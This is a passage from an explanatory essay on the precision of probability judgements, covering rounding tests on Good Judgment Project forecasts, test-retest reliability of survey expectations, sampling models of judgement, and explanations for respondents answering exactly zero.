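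| 15–28% or 72–85% | 16.2% (12.1%) | 4.3% (3.7%) |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 7.0% (4.1%) | 2.3% (2.2%) |
| 43–56% | 1.8% (1.0%) | 1.3% (1.1%) |

The negative median means that rounding slightly improved the typical score for the full group's most extreme forecasts. Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy in every part of the scale, which supports the study's claim that its result doesn't depend on extreme forecasts, although the size of the result does.

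Some of the contrast comes from expressing the increase in the penalty as a percentage. Moving a calibrated forecast by five points adds 0.0025 to the average penalty wherever it starts, but that is 1% of the penalty for a forecast of 50% and 13% of the penalty for a forecast of 2%. The choice of midpoints also contributes, because a forecast of exactly 50% is already at the middle of its bin and doesn't move, whereas a forecast of 0% moves to about 7%. Forecasts of 0% and 100% made up 19% of the data.

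Friedman and colleagues therefore tried rounding to the average forecast in each bin instead of the midpoint, which brings the outermost values closer to 0 and 100. They still found losses, although these were smaller for most groups, according to the draft.

The official scale that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2015 also has seven categories, but the lowest stops at 5% and the highest starts at 95%. Rounding to this scale worsened superforecasters' scores by a mean of 6.1% and a median of 1.7%, compared with 40.4% and 10.2% for equal bins. Much of the damage from equal bins therefore came from turning forecasts like 1% and 2% into 7%. The narrow end categories have a drawback, because the ones between them and the middle must be wider. In the draft, rounding to the official scale worsened scores on 72% of questions, slightly more than the 68% for equal bins, even though the average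 loss was smaller.

These results are good evidence that a superforecaster's 2% means something different from her 7%, but they don't show whether she can distinguish 0.1% from 1%. That difference barely affects the Brier score, and when Friedman and colleagues repeated the analysis with the logarithmic score, they first replaced every forecast of 0% with 1% to avoid infinite penalties.

### How many bins a forecaster needs

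Friedman and colleagues summarised precision in one number, a threshold called B*. They rounded a set of forecasts to two bins, then three, and so on, each time testing whether the rounded forecasts scored significantly worse than the originals. B* is the smallest number of bins at which they could no longer detect a loss. They used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 5% level, which compares each forecast's score before and after rounding and checks whether the losses outweigh the gains.

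When they calculated B* for each question, pooling everyone who answered it, the average was 6.1 bins, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and 42% of questions had more than seven. When they calculated it for each superforecaster, pooling all the questions she answered, the average was 11.3 bins, with a standard deviation of 5.6. Eleven bins are about nine points wide, so by this measure the typical superforecaster is slightly more precise than a scale with ten-point steps.

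The 11.3 and the 6.1 aren't directly comparable, because one describes people and the other describes questions. A fairer comparison comes from the study's regression on individuals, which predicts a B* of about 3.6 (bins 27 points wide) for a man of average age and accuracy who isn't a superforecaster.

B* depends on how much data there is, because a larger sample lets the test detect a smaller loss, so he may be able to distinguish more than three or four levels of probability. In the regression, people who answered more questions had a higher B*, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefits of practice from the effect of sample size. Superforecasters still had a B* about 5.6 bins higher than others after adjusting for the number of questions, training, teamwork and accuracy, so sample size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Training added about 0.7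 bins and working in a team about 0.4, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

Bin boundaries can also fall on the round numbers people like to use. Suppose someone gives only multiples of ten. With ten equal bins, 10%, 20% and so on lie exactly on the boundaries, and the method assigns each at random to the bin above or below. Her 10% becomes 5% or 15%, and every other answer also moves by five points, although rounding to the nearest ten would have changed nothing. As a result, B* can exceed the number of distinctions she actually makes.

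In *Returns to Precision*, a set of slides on the GJP results, Mellers asks both how many distinctions forecasters make and how many they need. B* comes closer to answering the second question, but it counts only the distinctions whose loss a statistical test can detect.

### From wide bins to single percentage points

Even a B* of 11 is not direct evidence about the difference between 42% and 43%, and the evidence on differences that small is more limited. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (excerpted in Econlib 2015) that forecasters who used single percentage points were more accurate than those who used multiples of five, who were more accurate than those who used multiples of ten. They also report that superforecasters lost accuracy when Mellers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5%.

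Mellers and colleagues (2015) describe this test more cautiously in their journal article than the book does. They tried rounding forecasts to the nearest 5%, 10% and 33%, and report a significant loss of accuracy for superforecasters at 10%. Other forecasters showed a loss only at 33%. They don't single out a significant loss at 5%, so the book's version may rest on a difference too small to be sure of.

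The fact that better forecasters tend to use finer numbers is also weak evidence that the finer digits carry information. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) quotes Mellers and colleagues' finding that superforecasters tended to use numbers "divisible by 1% and only 1%", such as 37%, while typical forecasters favoured multiples of ten. Careful people may both forecast well and use finer numbers, without the finer numbers making their forecasts better. In Friedman and colleagues' regression, the share of a person's forecasts that weren't multiples of ten didn't significantly predict B* once the other variables were included. Econlib comments that the link between fine numbers and accuracy "could easily reverse if widely known", presumably because poor forecasters would start adding digits to look good.

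A formula from weather forecasting makes it clearer what useful digits would require. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008), worked out exactly how the Brier score changes when an analyst replaces the forecasts in a bin with their average:

change in Brier score = 2 × (covariance of forecasts and outcomes within the bin) − (variance of forecasts within the bin)

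If the result is positive, rounding makes the score worse. Dividing by the variance shows that the finer forecasts score better than their average if, within the bin, events become more than half a percentage point more frequent for each percentage point that the forecast rises.

The finer digits in a forecast can carry information even when a rounding test finds no loss from removing them. Suppose a forecaster says 12% for half the events in a bin and 18% for the other half, and rounding changes both forecasts to 15%. If the first group happens 13% of the time and the second 17%, each of her forecasts is one point off and the rounded forecast is two points off, so rounding worsens her score. If the frequencies are 14% and 16%, each of her forecasts is two points off and the rounded forecast is only one point off, so rounding improves her score. The digits carry information in both cases,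 because the events she puts at 18% happen more often than those she puts at 12%. In the second case she has exaggerated a real difference, and an analyst who knew this could do better than rounding by moving her forecasts partway towards 15%.

### Can a digit be useful if the forecaster can't reliably tell it from the next?

Defenders of fine forecasts argue that the finer digits can carry information. For example, a forecaster might recognise only two kinds of long shot, those with a 10% chance and those with a 15% chance. She is 60% confident that a new case is the first kind, so she says 12%. She has no separate category for 12% cases, but 12% is the average of 10% and 15%, weighted by her confidence in each. Rounding it to 10% would ignore the 40% chance she gives to the case being the second kind.

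It seems more natural to suppose that people estimate probabilities with some error, and that better forecasters make smaller errors, than that everyone chooses from a fixed set of evenly spaced probabilities. Suppose the true chances of the events have a standard deviation of 20 points, a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, and both roughly follow a bell curve. Each extra point in her forecast then corresponds to an average increase of 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8 points in the true chance. This holds between 42% and 43% just as it does between 40% and 50%, even though her typical error is ten times the gap between 42% and 43%. In this model, there is no level of precision beyond which extra digits become useless.

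According to Stephenson and colleagues' formula, however, keeping her exact numbers instead of rounding them to the nearest 5% would improve her Brier score by only about 0.0001, less than 0.1% of the average GJP score of 0.153.

A tournament of ordinary length is too short to detect so small a gain. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an analysis of luck and skill in prediction contests, considers a forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off. Her expected penalty is only 0.01 higher than that of a rival who knows the true probabilities. She has a 16% chance of beating the rival over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

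For events with a true chance near 50%, the number of questions required grows with the inverse square of the error. It takes 400 questions to reduce a forecaster's chance of winning by luck to 2% if she is ten points off, and 40,000 if she is one point off. For events with a true chance of 2%, about 3,100 questions would be enough to detect the one-point error, because the outcomes vary less. GJP had 380 questions, and its 888,328 forecasts don't make up for that because forecasts on the same question all depend on one outcome.

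The defenders are right that a statistically insignificant loss can still be a loss, but their argument assumes that the last digit comes from the forecaster's judgement. If she picks 43% over 42% because it looks more carefully considered, the digit is random and rounding it away would help her slightly. Random variation of a couple of points would affect superforecasters' scores too little for them to notice. This undermines some defenders' reply that superforecasters use such numbers constantly and would have learned to stop if the digits were noise.

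### Adding noise instead of rounding

Another way to test precision is to add random noise to the forecasts and measure how much worse they score. An analyst converts each forecast to log-odds, adds a random amount that is equally likely to be positive or negative, converts the result back to a probability and scores it. She repeats this many times, averages the scores, and increases the noise until the average is worse by a chosen amount. If only a little noise is needed, the forecasts count as precise under this test.

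Unlike binning, this method needs no midpoints and has no boundaries for forecasts to fall on. Log-odds also suit the way evidence changes a credence. The result still depends on how much worsening the analyst tolerates.

A more serious problem arises if she uses the logarithmic score, as the test's proponents do. Suppose the forecast is 20%, or odds of 1:4, and the noise either doubles or halves the odds. The forecast becomes 33.3% or 11.1%. The average penalty rises from 1.609 to 1.648 if the event happens and from 0.223 to 0.262 if it doesn't, an increase of 0.038 in both cases.

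The penalties for the two outcomes differ only by the forecast's log-odds, and adding noise centred on zero to the log-odds leaves their average unchanged. The noise therefore raises the expected penalty by an amount that depends on the forecasts but not on the outcomes. The test would give the same result if the analyst replaced all the outcomes with coin tosses. It measures how extreme the forecasts are and doesn't show whether their digits carry information.

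When the noise is added in log-odds and the forecasts are scored with the Brier score, the effect of the noise depends on the outcome. In the same example, the noise raises the average penalty by about 0.022 if the event doesn't happen and lowers it by about 0.023 if it does. A more direct test would shuffle the last digits among forecasts in the same bin. That would keep the spread of the forecasts and break only the connection between the digits and the outcomes, so consistently worse scores would be evidence that the digits were informative.

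### Whose precision is it?

All these tests alter numbers after people have given them. GJP didn't randomly assign some forecasters to a coarse scale and others to a fine one, so its data can't show how people would forecast if they had to answer in words or in multiples of 10%. Friedman and colleagues reply that an analyst must place her judgement on the number line before choosing a phrase, and that nobody can score "high confidence" without knowing whether it meant 70% or 90%. Both points are reasonable. But a fine scale might make people think harder, in which case rounding their answers afterwards would understate its value. Or it might lead them to make arbitrary distinctions they would avoid on a coarser one.

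*Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested different confidence scales on language models, not people. The models' ratings clustered on a few round numbers, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently better ratings than one from 0 to 100. People may respond differently, but the result shows that offering more options doesn't guarantee more informative answers.

Competition can also make a tournament forecast differ from what the forecaster believes. *Who has the best probabilities?* points out that someone in second or third place near the end of a contest may announce 100% for an outcome she puts at 55%, because an honest forecast is unlikely to win. Other forecasts are precise because the forecaster took them from someone else. The paper describes a contest in which one player submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds throughout. GJP's team members could similarly adjust their numbers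 after seeing their teammates' numbers. The digits in such forecasts may well carry information, but the forecaster might not have been able to produce them alone.

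## How repeatable is one person's probability judgement?

A survey usually asks each person each question only once. If a woman says 60% today but would have said 45% last week, and has learned nothing in between, her 60% is weak evidence that she thinks the event more likely than not. The more people's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed, the less a single answer can convey, however fine the scale.

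### The same people twice in a month

Members of a Dutch household panel answered two surveys in the same month that both asked about their chances of living to various ages, which allows a fairly direct check of repeatability. The Pension Barometer accepted whole numbers from 0 to 100, the DNB Household Survey only from 0 to 10. *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations* (de Bresser, 2016) compares the answers in 2,187 matched pairs of questionnaires from 2011 and 2012, with a median gap of one week. The correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, depending on the respondents' sex and the age in question, about as high as for survey questions on well-being.

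Even with correlations of this size, a person's two answers can differ widely. Among men asked about living to 75, the answers had a standard deviation of 23 points in one survey and 19 in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.66. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, the difference between a man's two answers has a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the two surveys are equally noisy, the random error in each answer has a standard deviation of 12 or 13 points.

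The table shows what percentage of the paired answers agree under increasingly generous assumptions about rounding.

| Age asked about | Identical | Agree if people rounded only as much as each scale required | Agree given each person's inferred rounding habit | Agree if people rounded as much as the numbers allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 22% | 37% | 46% | 77% |
| 80 | 22% | 31% | 40% | 75% |
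| 85 | 18% | 26% | 34% | 68% |
| 90 | 16% | 24% | 32% | 61% |
| All shared ages together | 9% | 18% | 27% | 63% |

The two surveys use different scales, so some answers can't be repeated; someone who says 65% in one, for instance, can't say it in the other. Allowing for that raises agreement only to between 24% and 37% for a single age. Agreement is much higher in the last column because its standard is very loose. It even counts 100% as agreeing with 55%, because someone rounding to the nearest 100 would turn 55% into 100%.

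Agreement was no higher among people who reported the same state of health both times, or who answered both surveys within four weeks. De Bresser therefore attributes the differences mainly to measurement error rather than real changes in belief.

Besides using different scales, the surveys differed in what came before the survival questions. In the Household Survey, these questions followed 14 others about health, on subjects such as smoking, drinking and visits to the doctor. In the Pension Barometer, they followed only one. On the questions about surviving to 85 and 90, which were compared only for people aged 65 and over, average answers were about ten points higher in the Household Survey. Random error alone wouldn't shift the average that far, so the format or the preceding questions probably had an effect.

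### The same question three times in half an hour

Laboratory experiments can keep the wording and the scale fixed. In two experiments reported in *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) asked a total of 143 students for the probability of various kinds of weather on a random day in England. The students typed answers to 40 or 60 questions, such as how likely it was to be icy, or icy and frosty, and then answered the whole set twice more in a new order. Each session took half an hour, so they had little chance to learn about English weather between repeats.

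Sundh, Zhu and colleagues analysed these answers in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, along with two new experiments on 180 people. One of the new experiments was about future events, such as an early general election. A person's repeated answers varied most when their average was around 50%, and least when it was close to 0% or 100%. According to the fitted curves, the standard deviation was 17 to 26 points for answers averaging 50%, depending on the experiment, and 7 to 9 points for answers averaging 10%.

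When people repeat a probability judgement, their answers near 0% vary less than their mid-range answers in percentage points, but not in log-odds. For example, a change from 2% to 18% is smaller in percentage points than a change from 30% to 70%, but larger in log-odds.

*Variance and accuracy in probability estimation from samples* (2020), a doctoral thesis with four experiments, found that the variation in a person's repeated estimates follows the binomial pattern, like the variation in the proportion of heads in a fixed number of coin tosses.

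### Judging from a handful of cases

That pattern suggests that people may judge a probability by recalling a few cases and counting how many include the event. Someone asked about the chance of rain might recall five similar days, two of them wet, and answer 40%. Asked again, she might recall a different five, three of them wet, and answer 60%. If each of the N cases she recalls has probability P of including the event, the variance of her answers is P(1 − P)/N, which is largest when P is 50% and zero when P is 0% or 100%. If people instead calculated a fixed answer and added random error of constant size, their answers would vary about equally along most of the scale.

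Simple counting would also be right on average, whereas people tend to overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts attribute this pull towards 50% to errors in memory. Their model, probability theory plus noise, supposes that each remembered case carries a mark showing whether the event happened, and that a person misreads any mark with a small probability d. She counts a case as showing the event if it did and she read it correctly, which has probability P(1 − d), or if it didn't and she misread it, which has probability (1 − P)d. Adding the two gives her average answer:

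mean report = (1 − 2d)P + d

With d = 0.1, she gives a 5% event an average answer of 14%, and a 95% event an average of 86%.

The model also predicts that the biases will cancel in certain combinations of answers. In probability theory, the probabilities of A and of B add up to the same total as the probabilities of "A and B" and of "A or B". Misreading adds the same total bias to both sums, so they should still match on average. Costello and Watts found that they came close to matching, even though the separate answers were biased. This is good evidence for the model, because there is no reason to expect unrelated rules of thumb to make the sums match.

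In the original version of the model, the person counts every case in her memory, so only the misreading is random, and her answers vary by the same amount whatever the probability. The experiments with repeated questions contradict this. In later accounts of the model, she draws a random sample of cases, so the variation depends on the probability, as it did in the experiments.

Zhu and colleagues obtain the same averages without any misreading. In their model, the Bayesian sampler, a person treats her sample as weak evidence and combines it with a prior about how common events generally are. The prior has a parameter b, and works as if she had already seen b cases with the event and b without it. If k of her N cases show the event, she reports the mean of her updated beliefs:

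report = (k + b)/(N + 2b)

Someone who has played a fairground game once and won would estimate her chance of winning at 100% by simple counting, but at 67% with b = 1. The formula's average over many samples is the same as Costello and Watts's, with b/(N + 2b) in place of d.

Sundh and colleagues used the variation in people's answers to distinguish the two models. Suppose none of the cases a person could bring to mind shows a certain event. If she misreads some of them, her answers will vary and average above zero. If she applies a prior instead, her answer will be above zero but the same every time. In all four experiments, the fitted variation reached zero before the average answer reached 0% or 100%, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. Estimates of N ranged from 2.7 to 6.7, and estimates of b from 0.24 to 0.35.

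Sundh and colleagues acknowledge that large enough random error in log-odds can produce the same pattern. Rounding might also contribute, because someone who answers 5% all three times for a rare event has an average above zero but no variation. Only 76 of the 323 participants individually showed a statistically significant effect, although the simulations suggested that three repetitions per question would often be too few to detect one.

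### What small samples imply about zero

Suppose that an event appears in 5% of the cases a person might bring to mind, and she draws ten. The chance that none of them shows the event is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Her answer then depends on how she turns the sample into a number:

| Rule | Lowest possible answer | Chance of giving it | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting | 0% | 60% | 5% |
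| Counting with misreading, d = 0.1 | 0% | 22% | 14% |
| Bayesian sampler, b = 1 | 8.3% | 60% | 12.5% |
| Bayesian sampler, b = 0.3 | 2.8% | 60% | 7.5% |

If people simply count, an answer of 0% narrows down the probability very little. A person would say 0% about 90% of the time for a 1% event, and 11% of the time for a 20% event. If she answered 0% for a 5% event and was asked again, she would have a 40% chance of giving a positive answer, most often 10%, even though she had learned nothing new. Anyone who took her first answer literally would conclude that she had revised a probability of zero.

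These figures assume that each case comes to mind independently of the last. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) drops that assumption. If recalling one dry day makes another dry day more likely to come to mind, simple counting will produce even more zeros for rare events, because ten similar memories contain less information than ten unrelated ones.

Simple counting gets people's average answers wrong, even though it might seem the best explanation for the many zeros in surveys. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the models to each person's averages in their first experiment, simple counting fitted best for one of the 59 participants, the Bayesian sampler for 40, and probability theory plus noise for 18.

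The Bayesian sampler fits the averages better but can't produce a zero. With Sundh and colleagues' estimates of N and b, its lowest possible answer is between 4% and 8%, depending on the experiment. With three samples and b = 0.29, it can produce only 8%, 36%, 64% and 92%.

The model therefore needs a response rule that turns the internal estimate into the number a person gives. Ordinary rounding produces too few zeros to serve as this rule. An estimate of 8% becomes 10% whether a person rounds to the nearest 5% or the nearest 10%, and an estimate of 4% becomes 0% only if she rounds to the nearest 10%. With b = 0.3, a person who rounds to the nearest 5% would need at least 12 samples before her estimate could round to zero, and a person who rounds to the nearest 1% would need at least 60.

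Zhu and colleagues' method gave larger estimates of sample size, with a median of 10 in one experiment and 48 in the other. But this method overestimated sample sizes by about 20 on average in simulations where Sundh and colleagues knew the true values.

People may instead report a random draw from their updated beliefs rather than the mean. *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) uses this version of the Bayesian sampler. It makes zeros common. If none of three samples shows the event and b = 0.29, about a third of the draws fall below 0.5%. But the draw also adds variation to the answers, so estimates of N and b that assume people report the mean might no longer apply. People may also answer zero for reasons unrelated to sampling, in which case a rule that accounts for every zero would wrongly attribute some of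 them to sampling.

### The Quantum Sequential Sampler

Huang and colleagues changed the Bayesian sampler to compare it with their own model on individual answers. The original version can produce so few different answers that a single report of 12%, when it can produce only 11% or 20%, would count as impossible and ruin its score.

The Quantum Sequential Sampler model has two parts. The first borrows its probability rules from quantum theory, so the order in which a person considers two events can affect the probability she gives to both happening. This is a claim about the mathematics of judgement, not about physics in the brain. The second part describes how she arrives at a number. Her possible answers start spread over the scale from 0 to 100, then drift up or down as she thinks, depending on her underlying probability and any general tendency to answer too high or too low.

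Just before the 2020 US presidential election, 1,162 people each gave 78 probabilities for Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning particular states. The new model fitted 66% of the people better than the modified Bayesian sampler. Its average score was 617 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, compared with 663 for the Bayesian sampler and 718 for random guessing. A version without the quantum rules scored 618, so nearly all of the advantage here came from the second part. On the older weather data, the two models almost tied, with 1,610 for the new one and 1,607 for the Bayesian sampler.

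In 72% of cases in the election data, the probabilities that people gave to an outcome and its opposite, such as Biden and Trump winning the same state, added up to more than 100%. Neither of the earlier models, probability theory plus noise and the Bayesian sampler, can explain this bias, because such pairs should add up to 100% on average under both. The new model can accommodate it through its general tendency towards high answers.

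The Quantum Sequential Sampler gives every whole number from 0 to 100 some chance of being the answer, so it allows zeros without a separate rounding rule. But it has no mechanism that favours round numbers, and Huang and colleagues suggest that rounding may be one reason it did no better on the weather data, where people typed their answers. In the election study, people used a slider that started at 50. Dragging it to 0 takes more effort than typing a zero, so the study is a poor test of how often people would choose 0.

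### How noisy answers can still be informative

The digits in tournament forecasts can be informative even when single answers have large errors, because random errors tend to average out. Suppose that many people judge two events, with probabilities of 5% and 6%, by drawing ten cases and counting how many include the event. Every answer is a multiple of 10%, so no single answer can reflect the one-point difference. But 60% of the answers about the first event will be zero, compared with 54% for the second, and the averages will approach 5% and 6%. With about 400 independent answers for each event, the expected gap between the averages would be twice its standard error.

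Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If the same people used the Bayesian sampler with b = 1, their averages would approach 12.5% and 13.3%. They would be in the right order and keep most of the gap, but an analyst would have to correct both to recover the probabilities.

De Bresser's survey results also become more repeatable when the analysis combines several answers. A model using all of a person's answers from both years separated the stable part of their expectations from the part that changed between years. The stable part had a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 between the two surveys, well above the figures for single answers. The correlation for the changing part was much lower. Such answers are therefore better for identifying which people are more optimistic than for detecting whether someone has changed their mind.

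## Why do people answer exactly zero?

Zero is the most common answer in some probability surveys. Lillard and Willis (2001), in *Cognition and Wealth*, tabulated 226,185 responses to the probability questions in the 1998 wave of the HRS. Of these, 39% were 0, 15% were 50 and 13% were 100. Economists call these three numbers focal answers, because people give them far more often than the values beside them. The share of zeros varies enormously between questions:

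| Event | Answered 0% | Answered 50% | Answered 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at some time in the future | 77% | 5% | 2% |
| Receive an inheritance | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| Move within two years | 66% | 11% | 4% |
| Lose your job | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| Enter a nursing home | 56% | 15% | 1% |
| Major economic depression | 14% | 26% | 5% |
| Live to 85 | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| Double-digit inflation | 10% | 32% | 7% |
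| Live to 75 | 5% | 25% | 21% |

The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which questions were asked. Zeros make up about 10% of responses for national events and a much larger share for events in people's own lives. Few respondents can have known much about inflation over the next ten years, and they chose 50 three times as often as 0, so zero doesn't seem to be their usual way of saying "I don't know".

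Psychologists have paid much less attention to answers of 0% than to answers of 50%, as Hudomiet and Willis note, yet a zero is at least as ambiguous. Respondents who answer 0% may think the event is impossible, or may be rounding down a small number. They may consider the chance too small to bother with, or have only a vague idea of it and pick the value that seems most likely. They may not have thought of the ways the event could happen, may not want to think about them, or may just want to finish the interview.

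### Zeros that people mean literally

Some zeros are probably close to the truth. Someone whose parents have died, and who has no other relatives with property, has good reason to report a 0% chance of receiving an inheritance. Other people answer zero because they have made a decision. A man who says 0% because he has no plans to move is stating his intention, although a fire or a job offer could still make him move.

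For other events, the literal reading of zero isn't credible. Hudomiet and Willis argue that only a person with a terminal illness could sensibly give a 0% chance of being alive in ten or fifteen years. In the 2002 wave, about 10% of people aged 54 to 89 answered 0%. Some were in their late eighties, judging their chance of reaching 100, which is very small but not zero.

The instructions usually ask people to use zero literally, to mean that the event has no chance of happening. The HRS wording, "absolutely no chance", is clear about this, though the survey's warm-up question about the weather explains only that 0 means "a 0 percent chance of sunny weather", which restates the number. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey in India in which people put up to ten beans on a plate to show how likely an event is. The interviewer tells them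 that an empty plate means they are sure the event won't happen.

These definitions differ slightly. "No chance" describes the event, while "sure" describes the person's confidence, and someone can be sure she won't move house without thinking it impossible. In ordinary speech, "there's no chance I'll move" is often just a firm way of saying no. Researchers could test how much the wording matters by randomly giving people different definitions, such as "impossible", "sure it won't happen" and "almost no chance". If the share of zeros stayed the same, people would apparently be using their own idea of zero.

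### What people say when asked about their answers

In 2016 the HRS asked a random subset of respondents, none of whom had a diagnosis of dementia, for the percent chance that they would develop it. Interviewers then asked whether the number was exact or whether they had rounded or approximated. Those who said they had done either could replace their answer with an exact number or a range. Of the 1,255 people with complete and consistent answers, 206 had first answered 0%.

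| First answer | Called it exact | Rounded, then gave one number | Gave a range | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 27.9% | 23.6% | 47.6% | 0.9% |
| Anything else | 27.1% | 13.2% | 53.9% | 5.8% |

People who said 0% were much more likely than others to call their answer exact. If their descriptions are accurate, most zeros are neither rounded small numbers nor signs of a vague belief.

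But no healthy person over 50 can rule out dementia, so these people had no good grounds for answering exactly zero. "Exact" is as hard to interpret here as it was in the American Life Panel. A woman who thinks her chance is 0.1% might consider zero close enough and honestly call it exact. The interviewers couldn't tell, because they asked no further questions of people who called their answers exact. A better follow-up would ask everyone who says 0% whether the event is impossible, possible but less likely than 1 in 1,000, or more likely than that.

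About a sixth of the zeros stood for a range of probabilities. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and at least a tenth of the ranges spanned 80 points or more. These figures come from only about 30 people, but they show that a zero can stand for much more than 1% or 2%.

People's explanations of their own answers may not be reliable, though. In *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, Dovern and Glas (2025) analysed a German survey that asked 2,174 households why they had given rounded probabilities for future inflation. Of these, 41% said the rounded numbers were their actual expectations, 24% said they wanted to simplify the answer, and 14% said they were uncertain about it. Yet those who cited uncertainty spread their probabilities over possible inflation rates no more widely than average. The question covered all multiples of five, so it doesn't show why people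 answer zero specifically.

### Rounding down a small number

If a person answers zero because of ordinary rounding to the nearest 10%, the probability she has in mind is at most 5%. Giustinelli and colleagues found that many people round more finely near the ends of the scale, and for them the limit is lower.

Rounding also implies that events rated at 0% should happen less often than events rated at 1% or 2%. Hill, Perry and Willis (2004) report a test of this among people over 70 in *Estimating Knightian Uncertainty from Survival Probability Questions on the HRS*. People who gave themselves a 0% chance of reaching a target age in 1993 were 13 percentage points more likely to be alive in 1995 than people who gave a very low positive number. People who answered 100% were 3.8 points less likely to be alive than people who answered just below it. So an answer of 0% didn't identify the people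 with the worst prospects, and some of the people who gave it must have had chances that weren't especially low.

The test doesn't show how large those chances were, because it covers two years of survival and the survey question covered a much longer period. It also doesn't show what the zeros meant instead. Vague beliefs, careless answers and misunderstandings of the scale could all have produced the gap.

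A change in the HRS scale also counts against rounding as the main explanation. In 1992 people answered on a scale from 0 to 10, so someone with a credence of 3% had to choose between 0 and 1. The HRS then moved to a 100-point scale, which allowed an answer of 3%, in the hope of reducing the heaps at the ends and in the middle. According to Hill and colleagues, the combined share of answers at 0, 50 and 100 rose instead, though the share of zeros alone may not have.

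### The modal response hypothesis

Lillard and Willis proposed that many zeros come from people who are unsure what the probability is. They suppose that a person has a second-order belief, a distribution over what the right probability might be. A woman considering whether she will enter a nursing home might find a 5% chance quite plausible, 20% a little less so, and 60% hard to rule out. Her credence is the average of all these values, weighted by how plausible she finds each.

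Working out such an average is hard, and Hill and colleagues note that people take only about 15 seconds over a question. According to the modal response hypothesis, people instead report the value they find most plausible, which is the mode, or peak, of their second-order belief. If the belief has a peak at each end of the scale, they answer 50 to mean "God only knows".

Hudomiet and Willis work this out with the beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, α and β. The height of the curve at a probability p is proportional to

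p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The parameters have a natural interpretation as a tally of cases. Suppose someone starts by finding every probability equally plausible. She then learns of α − 1 cases in which the event happened and β − 1 cases in which it didn't. Bayes' rule gives her the belief Beta(α, β), with

mean = α / (α + β)

mode = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

The mode is the proportion of known cases in which the event happened. If a woman knows five people similar to herself, one of whom entered a nursing home, her belief about her own chance of entering one is Beta(2, 5), which has a mean of 29% and a mode of 20%. If she knows three similar people, none of whom entered a home, her belief is Beta(1, 4), which has a mean of 20% and a mode of 0%.

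The formula for the mode works when both parameters are above 1. When either is below 1, the curve is highest at one or both ends of the scale, and the model needs separate rules:

| α | β | Shape of the belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Above 1 | One hump | The mode, perhaps rounded |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | Highest at 0, then falling | 0% |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | Rising to a peak at 100 | 100% |
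| Below 1 | Below 1 | A peak at each end | 50% |

Suppose a person's belief about an event's probability follows a Beta(0.8, 3) distribution. The mean is 0.8/3.8, or 21%, but the peak is at 0, so she answers 0% if she reports the peak. She is still far from thinking the event impossible. She thinks there is a 78% chance that the right probability is above 5%, and a 9% chance that it is above 50%.

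Her answer depends heavily on how vague her belief is. The beliefs below all have the same mean of 21%, and they become vaguer from top to bottom:

| Second-order belief | Mean | Answer before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 30) | 21% | 19% |
| Beta(1.6, 6) | 21% | 11% |
| Beta(0.8, 3) | 21% | 0% |
| Beta(0.08, 0.3) | 21% | 50% |

As the belief gets vaguer, the answer falls to 0% and then jumps to 50%, although the credence never changes. The original version of the hypothesis, by Lillard and Willis, treats the last row differently. In that version, people whose beliefs have two peaks answer 0% if the peak near zero is clearly the larger, and 50% only if they can't tell which is larger. Hudomiet and Willis simplify this by assigning 50% to every belief with two peaks.

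Hudomiet and Willis say that a belief with a beta parameter below 1 can't come from evidence, because nobody can observe a negative number of cases. They attribute such beliefs to having almost no information. Their reasoning holds for someone who starts by finding every probability equally plausible, but people can start with other beliefs. If a woman starts with Beta(0.8, 1), which leans slightly towards low probabilities, and then learns of two people who stayed out of nursing homes, Bayes' rule gives her Beta(0.8, 3).

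The hypothesis makes it much easier to justify a large revision of a reported zero. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises a 5% credence, which someone might round to zero, to about 30%, but it raises a 21% credence to 68%. The reported answer can also change more than the credence does. If the woman whose belief is Beta(0.8, 3) learns of one person like her who did enter a nursing home, her belief becomes Beta(1.8, 3). Her credence rises from 21% to 37.5%, while her answer rises from 0% to 29%.

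### How well the hypothesis fits the evidence

Lillard and Willis tested their idea on the warm-up question about whether tomorrow will be sunny. They grouped the answers by place and month, so that the chance of sun varied for reasons unrelated to how vague people's beliefs were. As the average answer in a group rose, zeros became steadily rarer and 100s became more common. Both 50s and non-focal answers were most common where the average was near 50%. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, and Lillard and Willis regard the match as almost exact.

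The test is weaker than it looks, because nearly any explanation of zeros, rounding included, predicts fewer of them in sunnier places. The group averages also come from the same answers the test is meant to explain, and some groups had only three people. If two of the three say 0%, the average can't be above 33%, whatever those two meant by it.

Hudomiet and Willis compared two models on the survival answers that 13,038 people gave in 2002. One model assumes that people report the peak of their second-order belief, or 50% if it has two peaks, and the other assumes that they report the mean. Only the first model reproduced the heaps in the real answers, with about 10% of answers at 0, 25% at 50 and 10% at 100. But it estimates how vague people's beliefs are mainly from the number of focal answers, so we should expect it to get that number roughly right. Hudomiet and Willis also accept that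 models of rounding might predict the heaps equally well.

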